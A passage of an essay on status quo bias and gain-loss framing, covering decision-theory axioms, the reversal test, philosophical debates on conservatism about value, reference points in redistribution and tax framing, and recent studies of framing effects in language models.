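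In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions in two preregistered experiments with 311 and 316 Americans, and found the bias in three of them. In the budget question, participants chose every split significantly more often when it was the current budget than when it was an alternative. Even the smallest effect multiplied the odds of choosing a split by about 2.5, enough to raise its support from 25 percent to about 45 percent. The bias was less consistent in the questions about investments and college jobs.

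The fourth question asked about the colour of a new car. In 1988 every colour had been significantly more popular as the status quo, but in the replication no colour showed a significant effect in both experiments. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because a buyer can change the colour just by telling the dealer, and knows exactly what they will get. Someone who moves to another college may have to leave friends behind and can't be sure of liking the job. If this explanation is right, part of the bias in the other questions is ordinary caution about the drawbacks and risks of changing. Participants may also have assumed that the commission had good reasons for its current budget. Caution about costs is a weaker explanation for the investment question, because participants were told that taxes and brokers' commissions would be insignificant.

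*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites the survey that comes closest to the ministry's double refusal. Researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with more reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred what they had, and only 5.7 percent wanted the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3 percent preferred what they had, and only 5.8 percent wanted to pay more for the better service. Unless the groups' needs differed greatly, their preferences depended on the service they already had.

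### An orderly preference for staying

A preference like this can be perfectly orderly. Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, proposed a theory of rational choice that allows for the bias and includes ordinary choice theory as a special case. A later paper by the same economists, Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, gives a simpler set of axioms, equivalent to the original ones when the number of options is finite. In words, they are:

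1. As long as the status quo stays the same, removing options that the agent didn't choose makes no difference to its choice.
2. The agent gives up x for y only if it would strictly prefer y when neither was the status quo. If it picks y from a menu while x is the status quo, it picks y alone from the same menu once y is the status quo.
3. If the status quo is so poor that the agent would accept any other option on the menu instead, it chooses as though there were no status quo.

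Masatlioglu and Ok proved that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when its choices fit the following procedure. The agent scores every option on one or more criteria. If there is no status quo, it picks the option with the highest total. If there is one, it discards every option that is worse than the status quo on any criterion, then picks the highest total among the rest. If no other option remains, it keeps the status quo.

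Suppose the agent's two criteria are the numbers of lives saved in the north and in the south of a country.

| Plan | North | South | Total | Choice if this is the present plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 100 | B |
| B | 55 | 55 | 110 | B |
| C | 100 | 45 | 145 | C |

With no plan in place, the agent chooses C. If it starts from A, it rejects C because five more people would die in the south, and moves to B instead. It then stays at B, although C would save 35 more people overall. But if it starts from C, it keeps C.

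This agent can't fall into the cycle of tea and coffee trades, because every move it accepts raises its total score, so it can never return to where it started. But the axioms don't limit how strong the bias is, so they also allow an agent that never leaves its present option, however good the alternatives are.

Consistency tests alone therefore can't expose the bias. Rewording the plans doesn't change the agent's choices, and nobody can extract money from it through a cycle of trades. An observer could vary the starting plan and see the choice change, but this test would miss some agents that favour an old arrangement. A health ministry that permanently fixed its reference point while it was running the stroke unit would satisfy every axiom of expected utility. If somebody replaced the unit with the screening programme, the ministry would still reopen the unit, even though 40 more people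 would die each year.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as inappropriately preferring an option because it preserves the status quo. They look for it by asking whether someone's judgements depend on an unlikely coincidence.

Their main case is a safe and affordable genetic technique that would make people more intelligent. Many people expect the consequences to be bad on balance. Cleverer people might be more easily bored, for instance, or better at inventing weapons. The reversal test is to ask these critics whether it would be good to make people less intelligent by some equally safe method. Most would say no. They must then think that society is at a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Average intelligence could have been at many levels, few of which are likely to be local optima, so it would be surprising if the present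 level happened to be one. The critics have to explain why it is, and if they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

An example shows why the test is good at catching loss aversion. Suppose that moving 1 percent of a budget from the south to the north saves three lives and loses two, whatever the current split. A planner who weights losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, with no diminishing sensitivity, scores this move at 3 − 2.25 × 2 = −1.5. The opposite move scores 2 − 2.25 × 3 = −4.75. The planner rejects both moves whether the current split is 40 to 60 or 70 to 30, so any budget they inherit will look like a local optimum.

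People who fail the test at first can still answer it, and Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to do so. The first is to appeal to evolutionary adaptation. The human heart is probably about the right size for the body, because natural selection would have removed hearts that were much too large or too small. This argument is weaker for intelligence, because the energy large brains need was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce but matters little now, and because evolution selects for reproduction rather than for good lives.

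Transition costs could also justify keeping the status quo. The metric system may be better than American units, but changing every sign, tool and textbook could cost more than it is worth. Bostrom and Ord accept this argument in principle. They think it fails for increasing intelligence because schools and laws would have to adjust only once, while the benefits would last.

A critic can also appeal to risk, since nobody knows what a cleverer society would be like. But the surprises could be good as well as bad, so uncertainty is a reason to prefer the present only if the expected harm of the change is greater than its expected benefit.

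The last answer comes from person-affecting ethics, the view that we should benefit people who exist or will exist whatever we do. On this view, we may have no reason to create cleverer people in place of others. The case for helping existing people still largely holds, and most of them would consider it a harm to lose some intelligence from eating lead paint.

### Running the test twice

Each of these answers requires someone to weigh costs and benefits by intuition, and the bias could influence that too. Bostrom and Ord therefore propose a double reversal test. For intelligence, it goes as follows:

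1. A poison gets into the water supply and can't be removed. It will cause everyone mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Should people take it?
2. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear. If nobody does anything, people will become more intelligent than they ever were, because the therapy is permanent. Should they put more poison into the water to prevent this?

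Most people would presumably accept the therapy and refuse the poison. Together, these choices lead to a society more intelligent than the original one, the same result that critics of enhancement rejected when it was proposed directly. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for the enhancement even if no poison ever appears.

The test relies on a conflict between two meanings of "status quo". Preserving it means keeping intelligence at its present level in the first step, but letting events take their course in the second. Someone who refuses to add more poison in the second step has already considered most of the drawbacks of living in a cleverer society, such as having to rewrite school curricula. This decision doesn't account for the risks of the therapy itself, because everyone has already had it by then. Bostrom and Ord set these risks aside by assuming that the therapy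 is medically safe.

They also acknowledge that someone may answer differently for a reason unrelated to consequences, such as the distinction between acting and allowing. The tests do not favour every change, either. A treatment that made everyone four inches taller would have small benefits, and buildings, clothes and vehicles would no longer fit. It would be reasonable to oppose both that treatment and one that made everyone four inches shorter.

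### Evidence for the present, or extra weight?

Evolutionary fit, transition costs and risk would all matter to an agent with no loss aversion, because they concern what will happen if the agent keeps or changes the present arrangement. The age of an arrangement can also be evidence of this kind. People have had time to see the faults of a policy that has lasted for decades, but they can only forecast the effects of a new one. Janhonen's *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* defends status quo bias itself on similar grounds, arguing that such inclinations probably have some enduring adaptive value. That is a reason to take reluctance to change seriously when we know little about the alternatives.

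But evidence should affect an agent's estimate of the consequences, and it should be counted only once. The ministry might reduce its forecast for the screening programme from 100 lives to 80 because new programmes often achieve less than expected. If it then multiplies the 60 lives lost from the stroke unit by 2.25, it has penalised the new programme a second time. The multiplier would still apply if the ministry knew for certain how many people each programme would save, so it can't represent doubt about the forecast.

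*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) uses a thought experiment to separate practical reasons for keeping an arrangement from extra weight given to the present. A genie offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road. It will reverse all the signs and give every driver vivid memories of driving on the right, and there will be no additional accidents. Many people would agree that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because people drive there now. Anyone who still wants to keep left is giving extra weight to the present, because the genie has removed the practical reasons for keeping left.

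### Is existing value special?

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher Cohen (2011) argues that giving extra weight to existing valuable things is sometimes justified. He defends a bias towards keeping them even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Someone can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not only for how much value it has, and can also value it for its special relation to them. He also briefly considers the idea that people must accept some things as given.

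As Nebel explains the view, we treat a painting or a university as a mere container of value if we are willing to exchange it for any slightly better one. He illustrates this with the biblical story of Job, whose children die and who later has ten more. Even if the new children are just as admirable, Job has reason to regret that they replaced the first ones. A large enough improvement can still outweigh the reason to preserve what already exists.

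The most serious reply to Cohen is that many of his examples don't require a bias. *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that someone who wants only the most valuable outcome can count a thing's historical significance as part of its value. Keeping a medieval cathedral may then be the more valuable outcome, even if a new one would be prettier. The paper grants that we may still feel a stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than to promote their value. The reply also seems to work less well for Job, whose first children mattered to him for reasons other than their historical significance.

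Quigley's explanation in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024) covers Job more easily. People become attached to the things that make up their lives, even things of roughly neutral value, and it hurts to lose them. This gives us a reason to favour things people are attached to over things nobody is attached to yet. An official could count this pain among the consequences of a change without giving extra weight to the present itself.

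Nebel uses Cohen's principle to argue that status quo bias can be fully rational. If we have a reason to preserve valuable things that exist, we have a reason to keep x when x exists and y when y exists. Someone who would keep whichever one exists is therefore consistent, because they are responding to a real difference between the two situations. They can also use Cohen's principle to partly answer the reversal test. Making people either more or less intelligent might damage existing ways of life, which counts against both changes, though the benefits of greater intelligence could still outweigh that damage.

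Jonathan Pugh, Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu had suspected that Cohen's principle was a product of status quo bias. Nebel agrees that the two are connected but concludes that the bias is sometimes rational. *Against Conservatism About Value* argues instead that we already know people have an irrational desire to keep things as they are, and that the principle turns this desire into a theory. This is the strongest objection to Nebel's argument, because the intuitions that support the principle can't justify the bias if the bias produced them. Nebel admits that he hasn't defended the principle against objections, so his conclusion holds only if Cohen is right.

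A parent who mourns a dead child isn't overvaluing the status quo, so bias is not a convincing explanation of Job's regret. But much of the example's force comes from love, and it is less clear that we should feel the same way about a painting we have never seen. Nebel also limits the principle in a way that matters for public decisions. It gives no reason to preserve injustice or harm, which he thinks usually outweigh the valuable things that exist alongside them.

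Even if Cohen is right, his principle gives the ministry no reason to count a life 2.25 times just because the present programme protects it. The principle might justify keeping an old painting when a slightly better one is on offer. But the 60 people who need the stroke unit and the 100 who need screening all exist already, so any reason to preserve existing people applies to both groups. The stroke unit already exists too, but it is valuable mainly because it saves lives. Nebel doubts that the principle protects even the original recipe for Coca-Cola, which he thinks isn't valuable for its own sake.

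## Can the reference point favour particular groups?

A ministry that measures gains and losses from its present programme protects whichever patients that programme happens to serve, without knowing who they are. Economists and philosophers test whether a rule favours particular people with a requirement called anonymity, under which an evaluation must stay the same when people swap positions. If one person has $15 and another has $5, an anonymous rule may rate the gap as acceptable or unacceptable, but the rating can't depend on which of them has the $15.

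Suppose an agent scores a distribution by adding up everyone's gains and losses:

Σ v(xᵢ − rᵢ).

Here xᵢ is what person i ends up with and rᵢ is the reference point the agent uses for that person. To keep the sums simple, each dollar gained counts as 1 and each dollar lost as 2.25, with no diminishing sensitivity. Anna now has $15 and Ben has $5.

| Final holdings | Measured from what each has now | Measured from $10 for both |
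|---|---|---|
| Anna $15, Ben $5 | 0 | −6.25 |
| Anna $10, Ben $10 | −6.25 | 0 |
| Anna $5, Ben $15 | −12.50 | −6.25 |

In the top and bottom rows, one person has $15 and the other has $5. An agent that measures from each person's present holdings still scores the rows 12.5 points apart, so it violates anonymity. An agent that measures both people from $10 gives the two rows the same score. Swapping Anna and Ben only changes the order in which the agent adds the same two numbers if they share a reference point, but it changes the numbers themselves if each has their own.

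The rule that favours Anna is still coherent as long as the reference points stay at $15 and $5, but it never gives equal weight to a dollar taken from Anna and a dollar given to Ben.

Anonymity doesn't guarantee equality either. If the agent measures both people from $0, or both from $20, all three rows tie. If it measures both from $20 and also has the diminishing sensitivity of the 1992 function, it would rather give one person the whole $20, regardless of which (a score of −31.4), than split the money evenly (−34.1).

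### Who keeps the advantage

Personal reference points can lead an agent to reject a change that would raise the total and make the shares more equal. Suppose 100 landowners have 10 units of income each and 100 tenants have 7 each. A canal would cost every landowner one unit and bring every tenant two, so everyone would have 9. Measured from present incomes, with losses weighted by 2.25, the canal scores 200 − 2.25 × 100 = −25, so the agent refuses to build it.

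If an earlier government has already built the canal, and the agent measures gains and losses from that point, filling it in would return one unit to each landowner and take two from each tenant, which scores 100 − 2.25 × 200 = −350. The agent refuses this too, so the people favoured by whichever arrangement exists when it starts measuring stay favoured. The reversal test is meant to catch this kind of case, where an agent refuses both a change and its reversal.

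With a common reference point, the agent would want the canal in both situations. Measured from zero, for example, total income is 1,700 without the canal and 1,800 with it. Other common reference points change the scores but not the decision, because the canal adds income overall and moves it towards people who have less.

The agent protects tenants just as firmly as landowners once the tenants have the water, so it isn't prejudiced in favour of landowners as such. But a rule that protects existing holdings most benefits the people with the largest holdings, and it gives no protection to a tenant who has never had any water.

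### Do people respect other people's reference points?

*Reference points and redistributive preferences* (Charité, Fisman and colleagues, 2022) presented more than 2,000 Americans with a situation close to Anna and Ben's. A coin toss had given $5 to one anonymous person and $15 to another. Participants could move money between the two and had no stake in the result. Some read that the recipients already knew their initial amounts, while others read that the recipients would learn only their final amounts. Either way, the recipients would not find out about each other or about the participant who moved the money.

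Moving $5 from the richer recipient to the poorer one made the two equal. When the recipients didn't know their initial amounts, participants moved $4.37 on average. When the recipients did know, participants moved $0.79 less. Most of the difference came from a rise in the share of participants who moved nothing, from about 12 to 25 percent. Hardly anyone compromised by moving only part of the $5. This makes sense if participants were thinking about disappointment, since a compromise disappoints the richer person and still leaves the two unequal.

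If everyone in the informed condition had followed the rule in the table, they would all have left the money alone. Only about 13 more people in every hundred did so, and most still equalised. Respect for the richer person's reference point therefore seems to determine the choice for a minority of people.

Ten sessions with small variations gave similar estimates. The effect was not significant at the 5 percent level in four of them, but Charité and colleagues simulated repeated experiments of the same sizes and found that three or four such results were to be expected. Nearly all the sessions were hypothetical, but the effect was still significant in the one where participants had a 10 percent chance of deciding real payments.

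Respect for property or a preference for leaving things as they were doesn't seem to explain the result, because either should also have made participants hold back when the recipients knew nothing. Participants might instead have thought that telling someone about $15 amounts to promising it. When the recipients had heard that their amounts could go up or down, the effect was somewhat smaller and only marginally significant (p = 0.096), so promises may explain part of the effect.

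It is also unclear whether people were projecting their own dislike of losses. *Reference Points and Redistributive Preferences* (Charité, Fisman and Kuziemko, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, reported that the effect came mainly from participants who took risks to avoid losses. The 2022 version found no stronger effect among people who seemed more loss-averse, and its measures of loss aversion barely agreed with one another. Many of the participants who gave different answers in the two conditions said that the recipients' knowledge hadn't changed their thinking.

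For comparison, Charité and colleagues ran another session in which some participants read that the initial amounts reflected scores on questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Those participants moved $1.81 less than participants who read about a coin toss. So knowing that somebody had got used to having $15 reduced the amount moved by a little under half as much as thinking that they had earned it.

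### When the wording chooses the group

In that experiment, everyone could see who was richer and what each person had started with, but tax law often leaves the starting point open. The economist Thomas Schelling used to ask his students whether rich parents should get a larger tax deduction for a child than poor parents, and they objected. He then pointed out that a deduction for parents treats childless couples as the normal case. If the law treated parents as the normal case, childless couples would pay a surcharge instead. The students also objected to making that surcharge as large for poor couples as for rich ones.

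McCaffery and Baron (2003), in *Framing and Taxation*, tested the example with figures like these:

| Couple's income | Tax with two children | Tax without children | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| $100,000 | $30,000 | $33,000 | $3,000 |

This schedule can be described as a bonus for having children, which gives rich parents three times as much as poor ones, or as a surcharge for having none, which charges the childless rich three times as much as the childless poor. Every couple pays the same tax under either description.

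Forty-nine people judged such schedules online, in both wordings and with several sizes of bonus and surcharge. On average, they thought the bonuses gave too much to the rich and the surcharges took too much from the poor. For couples with one earner, 19 people showed this combination and one showed the opposite. Participants also rated bonuses as fairer overall than equivalent surcharges. The sample was small, and fewer than half of the participants completely reversed their judgments. An earlier study by Stefan Traub, with 219 employees of German firms, also found that people preferred bonuses to surcharges, but it found no support for Schelling's reversal.

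Kuehnhanss and Heyndels (2018), in *All’s fair in taxation*, found a clear reversal among people who help to decide real budgets. They surveyed 608 local politicians in Flanders. Half of the questionnaires asked how much more a couple with a first child should receive each month than a childless couple, and the other half asked how much less a childless couple should receive than a couple with a first child. FREE Policy Briefs' *When Fair Isn’t Fair* gives the average answers for couples with different net monthly incomes:

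| Couple's income | "How much more with a child?" | "How much less without one?" |
|---|---|---|
| €2,000 | €330 | €178 |
| €6,000 | €132 | €368 |

Changing the wording cut the poorer couple's premium for having a child almost in half and nearly tripled the richer couple's. The effect was weaker when the politicians considered a tax advantage for cars with an environmental certificate. For a €45,000 car, they set the advantage at €778 when the question described a saving for certified cars and at €1,333 when it described an extra charge for the others. In both scenarios, the size of the effect depended on the ideology of the politician's party.

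A wish to help the poor doesn't justify these answers. A larger bonus does give money to poor parents, and a larger surcharge does take money from rich couples without children, but a government that wants the rich to pay more can raise taxes equally on rich parents and rich childless couples, leaving the gap between them unchanged. The politicians saw no tax table, so they may have imagined different basic payments under the two wordings. McCaffery and Baron's participants can't be defended this way, because they had the figures in front of them.

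An agent can avoid the trap by writing out all four tax bills before judging any of them. It can then decide separately how much more the rich should pay than the poor, and how much less parents should pay than childless couples at each income. Writing out the bills doesn't settle either question, but it keeps the agent from basing its answers on the word "bonus".

Even a complete table can draw attention to one group's complaint. In another experiment, McCaffery and Baron asked 100 people about taxing husbands and wives separately. Under this system, marriage doesn't change anybody's tax, but a couple with one earner on $50,000 pays $12,600 and a couple with two earners on $25,000 each pays $5,600. People liked the system less when the table put these two couples side by side than when it put married people next to unmarried ones, even though both versions included all the figures.

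### Tax paid or money left

The unit in which people state a tax also affects what they consider fair. McCaffery and Baron asked 62 people to fill in fair taxes, in dollars or percentages, for families with different incomes. For a family earning $25,000, the average was about 9 percent of income with either unit. For a family earning $200,000, it was 16.8 percent when people answered in dollars and 24.6 percent when they answered in percentages. People who write down dollar amounts can see that the rich family already pays much more, even if its rate is hardly higher.

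In that task, participants could raise or lower the total tax. Reimers (2009) fixed the total in *A paycheck half-empty or half-full?*, so if one person paid less, the other had to pay more. One man earned £50,000 and another earned £20,000, and together they owed £19,000 in tax. Participants used a slider to divide the bill between the two men. The screen showed each division either as tax paid or as money left, in either pounds or percentages. Reimers recruited 384 people and analysed the answers of 311, after removing duplicates, people who had rushed and a few outliers.

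Converting the average results back into pounds gives roughly these bills for the lower earner:

| Wording | In pounds | In percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Tax paid | £5,200 | £3,700 |
| Money left | £4,300 | £4,100 |

If both men paid the same rate, the lower earner would owe about £5,400. People who thought about pounds of tax therefore chose something close to a flat tax, while people who thought about pounds left after tax shifted around £900 of the bill to the higher earner. With percentages, the difference between "paid" and "left" was reversed and fell just short of statistical significance.

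Reimers suggests that "tax paid" may lead people to compare each man's final income with his gross income, a personal reference point, and "money left" to compare it with zero, a common one. If this is right, the results in pounds show that people are kinder to the lower earner when they use the common reference point. But the explanation doesn't predict the results in percentages. Reimers also offers a simpler explanation, that people consider a different question about fairness under each wording. "Tax paid" makes them think about what a person should contribute, and "money left" about what a person should have to live on.

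### Reasons to honour personal reference points

There are respectable reasons for using personal reference points, even though they have mostly seemed to favour the better-off so far. One is that disappointed expectations hurt. If Anna was counting on $15, getting $10 may leave her feeling worse than Ben does with the same amount. The factor of 2.25 would then describe Anna's feelings, not the agent's preference for her. An agent that added up well-being could be anonymous about well-being but not about money, because the total would stay the same if Anna and Ben swapped levels of well-being.

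This is a good reply to the charge of partiality, but it makes the weight on losses an empirical question. The 1992 estimate came from choices between gambles, which don't show how much a loss hurts once it has happened. Charité and colleagues explain that economists have mostly avoided asking whether a planner should count people's feelings about gains and losses or treat them as mistakes.

They also point out that people adjust to changes in income. If the pain of a lower income fades over a few years, a planner who counted it in full could still redistribute a good deal. And if people become more attached to a high income the longer they have it, the planner has a reason to redistribute early. Measuring from the present makes equality look harmful, but a planner who looks several years ahead could find delay more harmful.

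An agent that counts feelings in this way faces a worse problem. Charité and colleagues recall that the economist Gunnar Myrdal, studying race relations in the United States in the 1940s, heard white Southerners argue that Black people needed less because they were used to living on little. Myrdal found the argument widespread in private, including among educated people, although it seldom appeared in print. The argument follows the same logic as Anna's disappointment. If people who have always been poor have low reference points, a planner who counts only gains and losses will record little loss when they stay poor, so their deprivation becomes the reason for not relieving it.

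Reliance is a stronger reason than disappointment. Someone who has had a high salary for years may have bought a house they couldn't keep on a lower salary. In a survey by Charité and colleagues, people proposed an average tax rate 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points lower for a person whose income had reached $250,000 five years ago than for one who had only just reached it. They may have been thinking of a mortgage or school fees, or they may have felt that the person had earned the money by spending five years in the job.

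The costs of moving house are real, and they would be the same for anyone with that mortgage. An agent can therefore count them without breaking anonymity, as long as it describes people's positions fully enough. For example, "has $10 after signing a contract that assumed $15" is a different position from "has $10". But the agent needs evidence of the contract, and can't assume that everybody who has more than their neighbours has signed one.

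Entitlement doesn't depend on feelings or costs. If Anna earned her $15, or somebody promised it to her, she may have a claim to it even if she would hardly notice the loss. But present holdings don't reliably show who is entitled to what. Suppose that Anna and Ben each had $10 until Anna stole $5 from Ben. If the agent measures gains and losses from what they have now, returning the money scores 5 − 2.25 × 5 = −6.25, so the agent lets Anna keep it. Before the theft, the same rule would also have scored taking the $5 at −6.25. To tell the owner from the thief, the agent needs a theory of entitlement, and once it has one, it has no obvious need for the multiplier.

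### One standard for everyone

The philosopher Hun Chung keeps the shape of the prospect-theory curve but takes the reference point away from present holdings. The resulting view, prospect utilitarianism, tells us to maximise

U(x) = Σ uᵢ(x),

where each person's utility uᵢ rises most steeply just below a threshold and flattens out in both directions. In Chung's original proposal of 2017, the threshold is the amount of resources a person needs to function adequately as a human being. The standard is the same for everyone, but the amount isn't, because someone with a disability may need more money to reach it.

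In *Prospect Utilitarianism and the Original Position*, Chung applies the view to John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or place in society. They do know general facts about psychology, and Chung supposes that these include prospect theory. Since they don't know what they have, they can't use it as a reference point and must assign one. Chung first considers an equal share of what society owns before people start to cooperate. The other possibility is whatever each group needs to make full use of its rights and liberties, which is more for a disadvantaged group that has to pay for extra training.

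With equal shares as the reference point, everyone has the same utility function and anonymity holds for money. With needs as the reference point, anonymity holds only for how far people are above or below what they need. If Anna needs $8 and Ben needs $12, giving them those amounts is better than giving Anna $12 and Ben $8. This departs from anonymity about money, but it works against Myrdal's Southerners, because being disadvantaged raises a person's threshold and being used to little doesn't lower it.

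Cato and Chung (2025), in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, say that the theory always brings as many people as possible up to the threshold, then favours the worse off. This makes it a rival to sufficientarianism, the view that justice is about everyone having enough. Chung's favourite test is the lifeboat, in which two people each need 10 units of medicine to survive and only 10 units exist. With the 1992 function, an even split scores about −18.5, and giving one person all 10 units scores about −17.1. The theory therefore favours saving one person over letting both die, and treats saving either one as equally good.

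Davies (2022), in *The Prospects for ‘Prospect Utilitarianism’*, objects that the curve gives the right answer in the lifeboat case but wrong answers in others. In one of his examples, Josiah is moderately far below adequate functioning, and treatment would bring him much closer to it. Kate will die without treatment, and with it she would live at Josiah's current level. We can illustrate this by placing Josiah 6 units below the threshold and Kate 10 below, with a treatment worth 4 units to either of them. Treating Josiah adds about 6.7 to the total and treating Kate adds about 6.2, so the theory implies that Josiah should be treated and Kate left to die.

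A similar problem arises if adequate functioning means a life of a certain length, say 80 years. Davies imagines that we can save either a 60-year-old who will live to 80 or a 10-year-old with a disease who will live only to 30. Both would gain 20 years. If we apply the 1992 function to years of life, the older person's gain is worth about 31 and the child's about 24, because the older person reaches the threshold and the child stays far below it. If we apply the theory only to how people are doing at present, we avoid this result but get another odd one. We would cure someone of an illness that will pass in a month before preventing one that will permanently disable somebody else next year.

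In these cases the theory treats people anonymously but still systematically favours those nearest to having enough. Davies also argues that Chung didn't need to abandon sufficientarianism to save someone from the lifeboat. Several sufficientarians already give weight to the size of a benefit, and survival is a large benefit.

In their reply to Davies, Cato and Chung defend continuity, the requirement that very small changes in people's situations shouldn't cause jumps in how we rank outcomes. A rule that gives people special priority until they reach a threshold can cause such jumps. Since nobody can measure well-being precisely, a small error could then move someone across the threshold and reverse a decision. Davies had answered that two outcomes with almost the same well-being may differ greatly in something else that matters, such as how freely people chose their lives. Cato and Chung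 prove that the requirement he rejects combines general continuity with the assumption that only well-being matters. Since he finds general continuity attractive, they conclude that his objection is really to that assumption.

Davies's most damaging objection is that prospect theory, the evidence for the threshold, doesn't imply that people's utility curves bend at adequate functioning. In Kahneman and Tversky's account, the same wealth can be poverty to one person and riches to another, depending on what they are used to. If someone's curve bends only at luxury, prospect utilitarianism may give them priority over a poorer person whose curve bends at a lower level. Advertising could raise people's claims on public money by persuading them that they deserve a better life.

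Chung could respond by fixing the threshold on ethical grounds, whatever people are used to. Then neither luxury tastes nor low expectations would affect anyone's share. But under Chung's theory we should maximise people's actual utility, and prospect theory would no longer be evidence that a given amount of help does the most good just below the threshold. Without that evidence, Chung's theory gives no reason to treat Josiah before Kate.

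## Do language models choose differently when harms are worded as losses?

Language models learn from text written by people, so they may have picked up people's habits of choice. In 2023, Binz and Schulz reported a framing effect in GPT-3, which is now only of historical interest. The 2026 studies of newer models seem to contradict one another. In some, wording changed the models' choices more than it usually changes people's, while in another the reasoning models hardly responded to it. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the tasks the models were given.

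### A sure option or a gamble

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) gave six models four problems built like the disease problem. The problems put at risk 600 people in an outbreak, a reserve fund of $600,000, 600 pieces of municipal equipment in a storm, and 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option saved a third for certain, and the gamble saved everything or nothing. The gamble had a one-in-three chance of success in the outbreak and storm problems, and a chance somewhere between 10 and 50 percent in the other two.

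Every problem came in a gain version and a loss version, so differences between the topics couldn't be mistaken for an effect of the wording. The models had to answer with only A or B. They made 11,519 choices in all, some after reading extra information on cards. The table shows how often each model chose the safe option without cards, and the gap in percentage points between the two wordings as the number of cards the models could read increased.

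| Model | Safe choices without cards (gain / loss) | Gap without cards | Gap with 2 cards | Gap with 3 cards | Gap with 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

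Without cards, all six models chose the safe option less often under the loss wording, as people do. In four of them, the gap was larger than the 50 percentage points that Tversky and Kahneman found among their students. Chandramouli and Gernand also surveyed 198 students. But these students always read about the outbreak and the fund as gains, then about the storm and the fire as losses, so we can't tell from their answers how much the wording mattered.

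The models weren't new when Chandramouli and Gernand tested them in November 2026. The three from OpenAI date from 2024 and April 2025. All six also answered directly, without writing out any reasoning first. (Gemini can reason before it answers, but the experimenters switched this off.)

When models could read cards, they chose from seven, on matters such as cost, timing and side effects. The gap was smaller than without cards in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble. In the outbreak, for example, the safe programme worked immediately and had mild, familiar side effects, while the gamble took about two weeks to work and had unknown side effects. Under the gain wording, the models already chose the safe option at least 83 percent of the time, so more reasons for caution could change their choices much less than under the loss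 wording. The gap could therefore have shrunk even if the better-informed models had remained just as sensitive to the wording. The prompt was also formatted differently when there were cards, which may explain part of the drop.

The cards also supplied the missing half of each description. One card gave the number the safe option would save, and another gave the number it would lose. In people, DeKay's complete descriptions had cut the gap by more than half. GPT-4o-mini opened both cards in at least four-fifths of its four-card runs, but its gap was still 66 points, larger than with no cards.

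In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the remaining gap came from the version of the outbreak in which 400 people will die for certain. With cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option there in 66 of 90 runs and GPT-4o in 59 of 90, compared with at least 96 percent of runs in every other problem. This version closely resembles the famous questionnaire, so the models may have reproduced a pattern from their training data. They may also have responded to the mention of deaths. Chandramouli and Gernand tested neither explanation.

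### A famous problem and a rewritten one

An experiment with a newer and rather different model somewhat supports the idea that familiarity matters. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, which TypeSafe AI built for fast decisions. Jev returns a choice and each option's probability for other software to use, rather than writing text.

In the original framing problem, Jev chose the certain option in all 500 runs with the gain wording and in 97 percent of runs with the loss wording. The choices barely changed, but the probability that Jev assigned to the gamble rose by about 34 points with the loss wording, from roughly 5 percent to roughly 40 percent. After Imperatrice and colleagues rewrote the problem, the loss wording instead lowered the gamble's probability by about 11 points, and Jev chose the certain option every time.

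So the human pattern appeared only in the version that textbooks discuss. Jev also solved a famous probability puzzle in all 500 runs but got an adapted version wrong in all 500. One original and one rewritten framing problem are too few to prove that Jev had memorised anything, but the results are a good reason not to judge a model by the disease problem alone.

The change in probabilities could matter even when the choice stays the same. Suppose a hospital's software acts on Jev's choice only if its probability is at least 80 percent, and otherwise refers the decision to a doctor. The software would act under the gain wording, where the certain option had a probability of about 95 percent, but would refer the decision to a doctor under the loss wording, where the same option had a probability of about 60 percent.

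### Asking for advice

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, studied advice instead of a choice between a sure option and a gamble. They wrote 240 situations in which someone was considering a serious step, such as starting a treatment, investing savings in a friend's startup, leaving a job to study for an exam, or signing a legal settlement. Each prompt included a probability, based on a 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent chance of a good result. For example, the investment might have a 60 percent chance of leading to a positive outcome in the gain wording, and a 40 percent chance of not leading to one in the loss wording. A third wording was meant to be neutral. Seven models answered each of the 2,880 prompts with "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

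Models answered differently under the gain and loss wordings in 32.4 percent of 6,644 cases, but they switched between yes and no in only 42 cases (0.63 percent). In 1,301 cases, a model was uncertain under the gain wording and advised against the step under the loss wording. In another 681, it recommended the step under the gain wording and was uncertain under the loss wording. These two shifts make up 92 percent of the changes, so when the advice changed, it was nearly always less favourable under the loss wording. A general habit of answering "no" can't explain this, because the question was the same each time.

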